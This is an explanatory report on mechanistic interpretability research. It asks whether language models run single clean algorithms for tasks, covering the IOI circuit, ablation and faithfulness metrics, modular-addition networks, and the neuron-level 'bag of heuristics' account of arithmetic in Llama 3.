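# Bags of heuristics, shifting circuits and backup components: do language models run clean algorithms for tasks?

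## What it would mean for a language model to run one algorithm for a task

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this to working backwards from a compiled program to readable source code. The comparison assumes that the network has something like source code, a compact procedure that it follows whenever it is given a certain kind of problem. For adding two numbers, that might be the schoolbook method of going digit by digit and carrying the one. In this report, a *task algorithm* is a single compact procedure that a model applies to every instance of a task.

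Training doesn't require a language model to learn a single algorithm for each task, and several lines of research suggest that models often don't. Models appear to do arithmetic using many overlapping rule-like parts. The set of parts that researchers find for a task changes with the wording of the prompt, and when researchers remove the parts that normally perform the task, other parts sometimes compensate. How much these findings show depends on what the parts are and how researchers test them.

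### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream*. There is one stream for each token position. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing of its own.

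Two kinds of component write to the stream. *Attention heads* move information between positions. A head at the last word of a sentence can read part of the stream at an earlier word and write a transformed copy into the stream at the last word. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can study or remove one head at a time.

The other kind of component is the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; some authors write "feed-forward layer"), which handles each position separately and consists of thousands of *neurons*. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output of such a layer, leaving aside a constant term, as

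output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is what the layer reads from the stream. Each neuron i detects a pattern, represented by its input vector kᵢ, and the product x · kᵢ measures how well x matches it. The function f typically turns negative products into zero. The neuron then adds its output vector vᵢ, scaled by the result, to the stream. The formula is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

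Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They drew 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random, took the 25 training snippets that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to text ending in a range of times. The test covered only each neuron's strongest activations, and weaker ones may look less orderly. An MLP layer's output is usually a sum of contributions from many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

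After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can estimate how much a head or neuron raised the logit of one token relative to another. This is only an estimate because the model rescales the stream just before converting it to logits.

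### The standard example: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about circuits comes from one small task in one small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The task is called *indirect object identification*, or IOI. They generated the prompts by inserting random names, places and objects into 15 fixed wordings, called *templates*.

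Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits, called the *logit difference*, was 3.56. Logit difference is the usual measure of performance on this task.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model solves IOI in three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop the name that occurs twice (John).
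3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They then matched three main classes of attention heads to the steps.

| Step | Class of heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the names and the repeat | Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream |
| Drop the repeated name | S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the last word, pick up that signal and turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John" |
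| Output the other name | Name mover heads | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary" |

The full account has 26 heads in seven classes. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name by a second route. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup heads contribute little until someone ablates the regular name movers.

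The evidence for these roles varies in strength, and it is fairly direct for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover head attending only to a given name, that name ranked among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They did not fully check the duplicate token heads, and they left the MLP layers largely unexplained, even though the model could not do the task when they removed all of these layers after the first.

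The three steps also don't account for all of the model's behaviour. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the repeated name's identity and its position, and the position signal has the larger effect. So even the second step uses two methods at once. Wang and colleagues also tested the model with an extra sentence about Mary added to the middle of the prompt. Both names then occur twice, and the three steps, taken literally, leave no name to output. The model preferred "John" in 23% of these cases, against 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Repetition therefore matters, as the proposed algorithm predicts, but the model still preferred "Mary" about three times out of four, which the algorithm as stated doesn't explain.

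Researchers still use the IOI task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with GPT-2 small, partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and partly because the prompts vary in controlled ways.

### Activation patching and ablation

The basic tool for finding out which of 144 heads matter is *activation patching*. Researchers replace a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its value on another input and measure how the model's output changes, which takes three runs in total.

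- **Clean run.** The model reads the normal prompt, and the researcher stores every component's activation.
- **Corrupted run.** The model reads a prompt with the crucial information changed. For IOI, the researcher might replace the second "John" with "Sally", after which "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely.
- **Patched run.** The model reads the clean prompt again, but one head receives its activation from the corrupted run. If the logit difference drops, the answer depended on something that head was carrying.

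The procedure also works in reverse. A researcher can run the corrupted prompt, insert one head's clean activation, and measure how far this restores the right answer. Rai and colleagues describe the original procedure as a search for components that are necessary for a behaviour, and the reverse as a search for components that are sufficient to restore it, at least partly. Researchers can also patch a single connection between two components, so that only one recipient gets the altered signal.

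*Ablation* is meant to remove a component's information altogether. The researcher has to replace that information with some value, and three choices are common.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average over a set of reference prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names. An average can still be a value that the component never produces. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the activations lie on a circle and their mean is the centre, which is not on the circle. *Resampling ablation* avoids that problem by using the component's actual value on another, randomly chosen input. If that input is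 a corrupted prompt, this is the same operation as activation patching.

The choice of ablation also partly defines the task, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies between prompts. In IOI the next word is always a name, so if a head carries the information that a name comes next, that information survives mean ablation but not zero ablation. Researchers who use zero ablation are therefore looking for the components that make the model output a name as well as those that pick which name, while researchers who use mean ablation are looking only for those that pick.

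### Scoring a circuit and comparing two

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. The remaining share is the circuit's *faithfulness*. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compute it as

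faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the task, b is the full model's score, and b′ is the score when every part is ablated.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model has 0.5, and the circuit has 2.9. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, or 80%. Subtracting b′ (0.5 here) gives an empty circuit a score of zero. Without the subtraction, an empty circuit would score 0.5 / 3.5, or 14%. Some published figures omit this subtraction. Wang and colleagues report that their IOI circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance, which is the plain ratio, since the circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56.

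These percentages depend heavily on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues tried different ablations on the same IOI circuit. They ablated connections where Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, used resampling in place of averages, and ablated at all token positions as well as at selected ones. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and some gave scores below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis (connections, at the specified positions) had a median well over 100%. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute such extremes largely to the way the score is defined. It is a ratio, so when the full model's behaviour on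 a prompt is weak, the denominator is small and the score can become very large. This makes the outliers less worrying, but scores still depend on the ablation method, so a faithfulness score means little unless the method is reported with it.

Researchers often compare two circuits by counting the parts they share. *Circuit overlap* (the Jaccard index) is the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts in the two circuits combined. If one circuit has 10 connections, another has 8, and they share 6, there are 12 distinct connections, so the overlap is 6 / 12 = 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for circuits with no parts in common to 1 for identical circuits.

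Overlap measures how far two circuits share components, which is only a rough guide to whether they do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") with its circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other"). The overlap in components was moderate, at 0.58. They then ran each circuit on the other's task, which is called a *transfer test*. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on categories. The same overlap thus came with very different transfer scores, in part because the category circuit is much larger and so includes more of what other tasks need.

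### Three claims inside "one algorithm"

The vision scientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a description of an information-processing system has several levels, and that the procedure the system follows is distinct from the physical parts that carry it out. For example, long division is the same algorithm on paper and on a chip. The statement that GPT-2 small "has an algorithm for IOI" conflates these two levels and contains at least three separate claims.

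The first is that **one procedure covers all instances**. For IOI, this would mean that on every prompt the model finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other. This is a claim about the algorithm, and testing it requires working out which rule each part follows and on which inputs. The neuron-level studies of arithmetic are the most directly relevant, because the "bag of heuristics" they describe is a collection of narrow rules with no overall procedure. The IOI prompts with both names repeated are also relevant.

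A second claim, about implementation, is that **the same components carry out the procedure on every wording**. Wu and colleagues looked for circuits prompt by prompt and found that different templates activate different ones, in some cases with almost no overlap. That counts against the second claim but leaves the first open, because two different sets of heads could carry out the same three steps. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue for something like this when the task is fixed and the input tokens vary in how common they are. The circuits they found looked different but largely did each other's work. Nor do shared heads show that two prompts use the same procedure, since those heads can pass along different information on each prompt.

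The final claim is that **each component is needed**, so that removing it damages the behaviour. Ablation experiments can test this claim. Wang and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either of them does. Removing one circuit doesn't change the model's behaviour. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own, but a researcher who found only one would have missed half of the mechanism. Yet the model runs a single, simple algorithm, implemented twice.

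A model can therefore have a task algorithm even if the second and third claims are false of it. The third claim can also be true of a model that has no task algorithm. For example, if a model used fifty narrow rules, each covering a different subset of the inputs, it would need every rule, but there would be no common procedure.

### Two research targets

Researchers who reverse-engineer models look for one of two things, and these claims matter more for one than for the other. Some look for *building-block mechanisms*, general-purpose components or operations that a model uses across many tasks. Elhage and colleagues, for example, studied very small transformers to find simple patterns that would carry over to large ones. Their best-known discovery is the induction head, which locates an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. If a text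 has already mentioned "Mr Dursley", an induction head helps the model complete the name the next time it starts. Other researchers look for *behaviour-specific circuits*, which they find on one task and describe in terms of that task, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Such a circuit can include building-block mechanisms. The IOI circuit has two induction heads, but the heads that depend on them use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John", so knowing what induction heads do in general was not enough to tell what they were doing in this task.

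## Small networks trained on a single task

Researchers can most easily tell whether a network follows one procedure on every input when the network has only one task and they can check every possible input. Much of this work uses *modular addition*, which wraps around at a fixed number p, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so 7 + 8 comes to 3. With a modulus of 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to check.

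Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of these pairs. It quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but still failed on the others, which suggests that it had memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds.

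### Adding by rotation

The network treats each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the *frequency*. With k = 1, counting from 0 up to p goes round the circle once, and with k = 2 it goes round twice. For each frequency it uses, the network works in three steps:

1. The embedding (the vector that the network assigns to each input number) gives the coordinates of a and b on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of their angles A and B.
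2. The attention heads and neurons combine these coordinates using two trigonometric identities, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. The output weights compare the resulting point with the position of every candidate answer c and add up the results over all frequencies.

The logit of c is then approximately

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

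where αₖ is the weight the network gives to frequency k. A cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 for every frequency at once when c is the right answer.

Take 7 + 8 modulo 12 with one frequency, k = 1, and a weight of 1. Neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. The number 7 is at 210°, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87). The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is the position of 3, at 90°. So 3 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get cos 30° = 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, gets −1.

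One frequency is much less useful when p = 113, because the points are so close together. The right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so a tiny error in the activations could put one of them ahead. Switching to another single frequency doesn't help because 113 is prime, so every frequency puts the same 113 points on the circle in a different order, and some wrong answer is always next to the correct one. But which wrong answer that is depends on the frequency, so adding several frequencies together separates the right answer from all the others. The network that Nanda's team studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5. The answer one higher scores about −2.0 (compared with 0.998 for frequency 1 alone), and the closest competitor, 16 away, scores about 2.6.

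The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. The formula with these five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the logits across all pairs. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple function of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the fitted functions, the network's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the network predicts better when only the part of its output that matches the proposed algorithm is kept.

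This network therefore has a task algorithm in the sense that it uses one procedure for all instances. The procedure isn't unique to transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes the same one in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. The paper's interventions on the weights show that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies.

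*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. Each neuron responds to one frequency and gives only a noisy signal about the answer. The neurons that share a frequency have their peaks spread evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the network adds up their outputs, much as individual errors cancel in a majority vote. Together the neurons follow one formula, but someone who looked at them one at a time would see hundreds of weak, overlapping detectors.

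### Clocks and pizzas

The identities in the second step require the network to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this because it scales the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, and removed this ability from some of them by fixing the attention weights at a constant. Those networks still learned the task perfectly, but apparently by a different procedure. Zhong's team call the rotation method the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*.

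A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-number circle, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on this one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line a midpoint is on. It can ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on by taking absolute values, which its neurons can do easily. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

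For a single frequency, and leaving out the weight, the two procedures give these scores:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is close to 1 when a and b are neighbours on the circle and falls to 0 when they are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 average to the centre of the circle, and so do 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10, so one circle isn't enough to distinguish these pairs. Using several frequencies largely solves this, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one of its circles left in the embedding, and 91.4% with three. A clock network with three circles got 100%.

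The score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between a and b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with constant attention but not in the ordinary one. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input's embedding. A pizza network treats both inputs alike, so the two responses should match. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result was 0.99 for the constant-attention network and 0.33 for the ordinary one.

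As Zhong's team turned attention up from constant to normal, networks shifted from pizza-like to clock-like behaviour, and some may combine the two. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. So even a network trained only on modular addition does not always learn the algorithm that researchers understand best.

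### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these procedures are all versions of one algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the two remainders are enough to identify it.

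Mathematicians call each of these lists a *coset*. A prime modulus such as 113 doesn't split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't directly help there. McCracken's team propose that networks use a looser version, the *approximate coset*, which is a set of answers that lie close together on the circle for a neuron's frequency. Each neuron is active for many candidate answers, but neurons with other frequencies are active for different sets, and the correct answer is the candidate with the most support overall.

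To compare networks, McCracken and colleagues grouped neurons by frequency and renumbered each circle so that every neuron appeared to have a frequency of 1. Neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention then looked much the same. They trained networks with one to four layers under a wide range of settings and replaced the neurons' activations with fitted sine waves, mostly without reducing accuracy. In transformers, the later layers required more complicated waves than the first. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks fit this prediction. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

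This is good evidence for a shared structure, but the shared algorithm is quite abstract. The network picks a few frequencies, builds neurons that respond to approximate cosets, and adds up their outputs. Multiplying coordinates and averaging them would both fit that description. McCracken's team compare the algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whatever data structure a programmer uses. On this account, the two kinds of network could differ in their detailed steps, as Zhong's team argue, and still share an overall strategy, as McCracken's team argue.

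In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the difference in detail disappears too. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong's team, then examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the filled disc that averaging produces, whereas a true clock would produce only the rim. The two designs were again almost indistinguishable by this kind of measure across hundreds of newly trained networks, and the researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. However, their geometric evidence concerns the neurons' inputs, while Zhong's team compared output scores and responses to small changes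 in the embeddings, and the two networks did differ on those. So there may still be a difference between them, even if "clock" is the wrong description of it.

### Exact evaluation of nested expressions

Modular addition has a fixed set of inputs, so it can't show whether a network has learned a procedure that keeps working on longer problems. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, tested this with expressions in brackets, such as ((2 + 3) * 4), where the network has to give the answer modulo 10. (The "circuits" in the title are diagrams of the expressions, not parts of a trained model.) The example has a depth of 2, because one pair of brackets sits inside another. The team used a *universal transformer*, which applies the same layer over and over. On each pass, the model does the following:

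- It counts brackets to find the most deeply nested ones.
- It uses attention to gather the numbers and the operation inside each of them.
- It looks up the value with a small MLP and puts the result in place of the calculation.

The example becomes (5 * 4) after one pass and 0 after the next. The model stops when there are no brackets left.

The arithmetic model has only 924 parameters. Ito's team trained it from random starting values on expressions of depth 1 and 2, and all ten training runs found an exact solution. The trained models then solved all 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30. A 280-parameter model for true-or-false logic and a 4,416-parameter model for operations on lists did equally well, except that one of the ten training runs failed for each.

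Much of this success comes from the design, because the researchers built in the bracket counting and the rule that attention can't cross from one sub-expression to another. The model had to learn which symbols open and close a bracket, which symbols should interact, and what each small calculation equals. More conventional transformers that also repeat one layer did far worse on the same bracketed expressions with the same training schedule. One version scored 100% on arithmetic at depth 2 but 10% at depth 3, no better than guessing, so a perfect score on familiar problems doesn't prove that a model has learned a general procedure. The comparison is limited because only one in five of the conventional arithmetic runs learned the training depths at all.

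Ito and colleagues also note that their model needs every bracket written out and can't directly handle long addition with a carry, the method taught in school.

### Why language models may differ

These experiments show that gradient training can produce compact, exact algorithms, and they provide examples of what such algorithms look like inside a network. They don't show that a model trained on general text learns such algorithms, because the experiments favour compact solutions in ways that language-model training may not.

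Nanda's network trained on the same few thousand sums 40,000 times under *weight decay*, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Memorising the sums takes larger weights than the rotation method, so the penalty gradually favoured rotation. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to solve unseen pairs. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, and sums are a small part of it. Rules that are right for most common sums might reduce its overall error almost as much as an exact method would.

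The task is also unusually well suited to a neat solution. Raising either input by 1 always moves the answer one step round the circle. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this symmetry in the training data leads gradient training towards waves of separate frequencies. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and most language tasks have no comparable symmetry. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that even some modular arithmetic operations have no known formula of this kind for researchers to look for.

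A pretrained model could also contain a compact algorithm and use other methods alongside it. Researchers have found trigonometric representations of numbers in pretrained models, but this finding alone doesn't show how much the models' answers depend on them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review interpretability findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and argue from them that language models contain both general mechanisms and shallow heuristics, so researchers have to establish which of them produces the answer for each task.

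## Neuron-by-neuron interventions on arithmetic in language models

Researchers can't check every possible input to a pretrained language model, as they can for modular addition, but they can pick one kind of prompt and examine the neurons that affect the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for simple sums in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers. They describe the mechanism as a *bag of heuristics*, an unordered collection of simple rules whose small contributions add up to the answer. Each rule is carried out by a *heuristic neuron*, which fires on a simple pattern in the numbers (a range, a remainder, a digit) and slightly raises the logits of matching answers.

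The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It covers two Llama 3 models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. The main results are for Llama3-8B, and the researchers report similar results for the other three.

### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

Each prompt has four tokens, for example "226 − 68 =". The two numbers in it are between 0 and 300. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the model has to produce the entire answer in one step. Nikankin and colleagues left out prompts with negative answers or answers too large for one token, and kept only prompts that the model answers correctly.

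To find the circuit, they patched in activations from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time. They scored each swap as

effect = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other prompt (38), and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. Suppose a swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6. The effect is then ½ (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

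Few attention heads matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, three heads matter for all four operations. One copies information about the first number to the final position, and the other two do the same for the operator and the second number. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, while multiplication needs 20. The first MLP layer adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. MLP layers in the second half of the network then write the answer at the final position.

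The circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. The researchers calculated faithfulness from the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The right answer's logit can be very close to the highest even when the circuit gets the problem wrong, so faithfulness is not the share of arithmetic problems the circuit solves.

They also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's activations. They trained a probe for each layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 numbers. Only probes at the "=" sign from layer 16 of 32 onwards were highly accurate.

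The team then patched the neurons in these later layers one at a time, and only a few in each layer had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept the 200 most important neurons per layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 per operation across 16 layers, and mean-ablated the others in these layers.

The paper says that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. This figure seems to come from the circuit overlap between pairs of operations, which averages 54%, and it makes the operations sound more separate than they are. If two sets of 3,200 neurons share about 2,240, the shared neurons are 54% of the two sets combined but 70% of each set.

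### How researchers match neurons to rules

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of operands. Many of the plots had recognisable patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 24 was highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. The team also converted each neuron's output vector into logits to see which numbers it promotes.

They call a rule *direct* if the neuron's activation depends on both operands and its output vector promotes the matching answers. For example, a neuron in layer 31 fires for sums of roughly 240 to 300 and most strongly promotes the tokens 254, 255 and 253. In an *indirect* rule, the activation depends on one operand, and the output vector often has no clear connection to the answer. One neuron in layer 16 fires for small operands but promotes 922, 169 and 322. The researchers think such neurons supply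 information for later layers to use.

They defined five types of rule by looking at the plots.

| Type of rule | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | First number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
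| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | 45 − 45 |
| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of two to four numbers | Result is 4, 5 or 7 |

An automatic procedure then compared every neuron with every rule:

1. It lists the prompts that fit the rule and counts them. Call this number k.
2. It ranks all prompts by the neuron's activation. For a direct rule, it first multiplies the activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer.
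3. It takes the top k prompts and works out what share of them fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron gets that label.

With operands up to 300, for example, 4,216 subtractions have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron gets the label for this range if at least 2,530 of its 4,216 strongest prompts are among these subtractions. A neuron can have several labels, and 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation got at least one.

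The 91% figure needs some caution. The threshold is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. Half of all first operands are even, so a neuron that responded equally to even and odd numbers would score about 0.5 on the rule for even numbers, and a slightly stronger response to even numbers would take it past 0.6. The procedure also tests a great many rules, including 83 modulo rules for each operand and 83 for the result. The researchers had no independent record of which neurons follow which rules, so they chose the threshold by inspecting the errors by hand.

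The result also depends on which rules are on the list. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same matching method to the 320 neurons with the largest effect on addition in Llama3-8B, but its rules covered only single digits of the result. The method labeled only 66 of the neurons (about 20%), yet a linear classifier could read each digit from the activations of all 320 with over 90% accuracy. Du and colleagues conclude that a neuron's strongest activations don't fully show what it does.

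### How overlapping rules can pick out one answer

The following toy example shows how individually vague rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose a model solves 226 − 68 with only four rules, each of which gives one vote to every number that fits it.

| Rule | 158 | 168 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is in 150–180 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
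| Result is in 140–165 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

Only 158 fits all four rules, though no single rule identifies it. A model can apply rules like these to the operands without first computing the answer. Both operands are even, so the result must be even. Their last digits are 6 and 8, so the result must end in 8. The first number is in the 220s and the second is in the 60s, so the result must be between 151 and 169, within the range of the first rule.

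A real model has hundreds of such neurons, which contribute by different amounts. Some raise the logits of wrong answers, and the indirect ones don't directly change any answer's logit. The right answer still wins because many neurons each raise its logit slightly, and it gets more of these small increases than any other number.

### Removing and steering heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by setting the activations of heuristic neurons to zero. In one experiment, they removed all the neurons with a certain label, such as "the first number is even", then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that don't, all of which the model had originally answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others. The labels therefore capture something about what the neurons do, since accuracy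 should have fallen equally on both groups if they were meaningless.

Even so, the model got about two-thirds of the fitting prompts right. The researchers say this is because several other rules favour the right answer on any given prompt, and because some neurons don't fire on every prompt that fits their rule.

In the other experiment, the researchers listed the rules that each prompt fits and removed the neurons that best match those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose labels didn't apply to the prompt. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since removing a neuron that is inactive on a prompt has little effect. But the experiment shows that researchers can use the numbers in a sum to predict which neurons the answer depends on.

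Knockouts only show that a model gets worse without certain neurons. Du and colleagues also tried to turn the right answer into a particular wrong one. They first zeroed all 320 of their neurons, which cut accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%. Zeroing 320 random neurons made no difference. They then ranked the neurons by how much each helped the classifier recognise a given digit. To change a final 6 into a 7, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

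This worked for 81% of changes to the units digit and 68% of changes to the tens digit. That is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because general damage to the model wouldn't produce the intended digit so often. The success rate varied widely. Changing a final 0 to a 9 worked 93% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 30% of the time. Du and colleagues suggest that this may be related to the helix-like shape in which models appear to represent numbers.

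### Wrong answers and the course of training

Llama3-8B gets 97% of these additions right but only 84% of the multiplications. To find out why it makes mistakes, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that it answers correctly with 50 that it doesn't. The prompts it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. But together those neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer.

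This result fits the bag-of-heuristics account, but it would also fit most others. If these neurons produce the answer, then on average they should contribute less to the right answer when the model gets the sum wrong, whatever method they implement.

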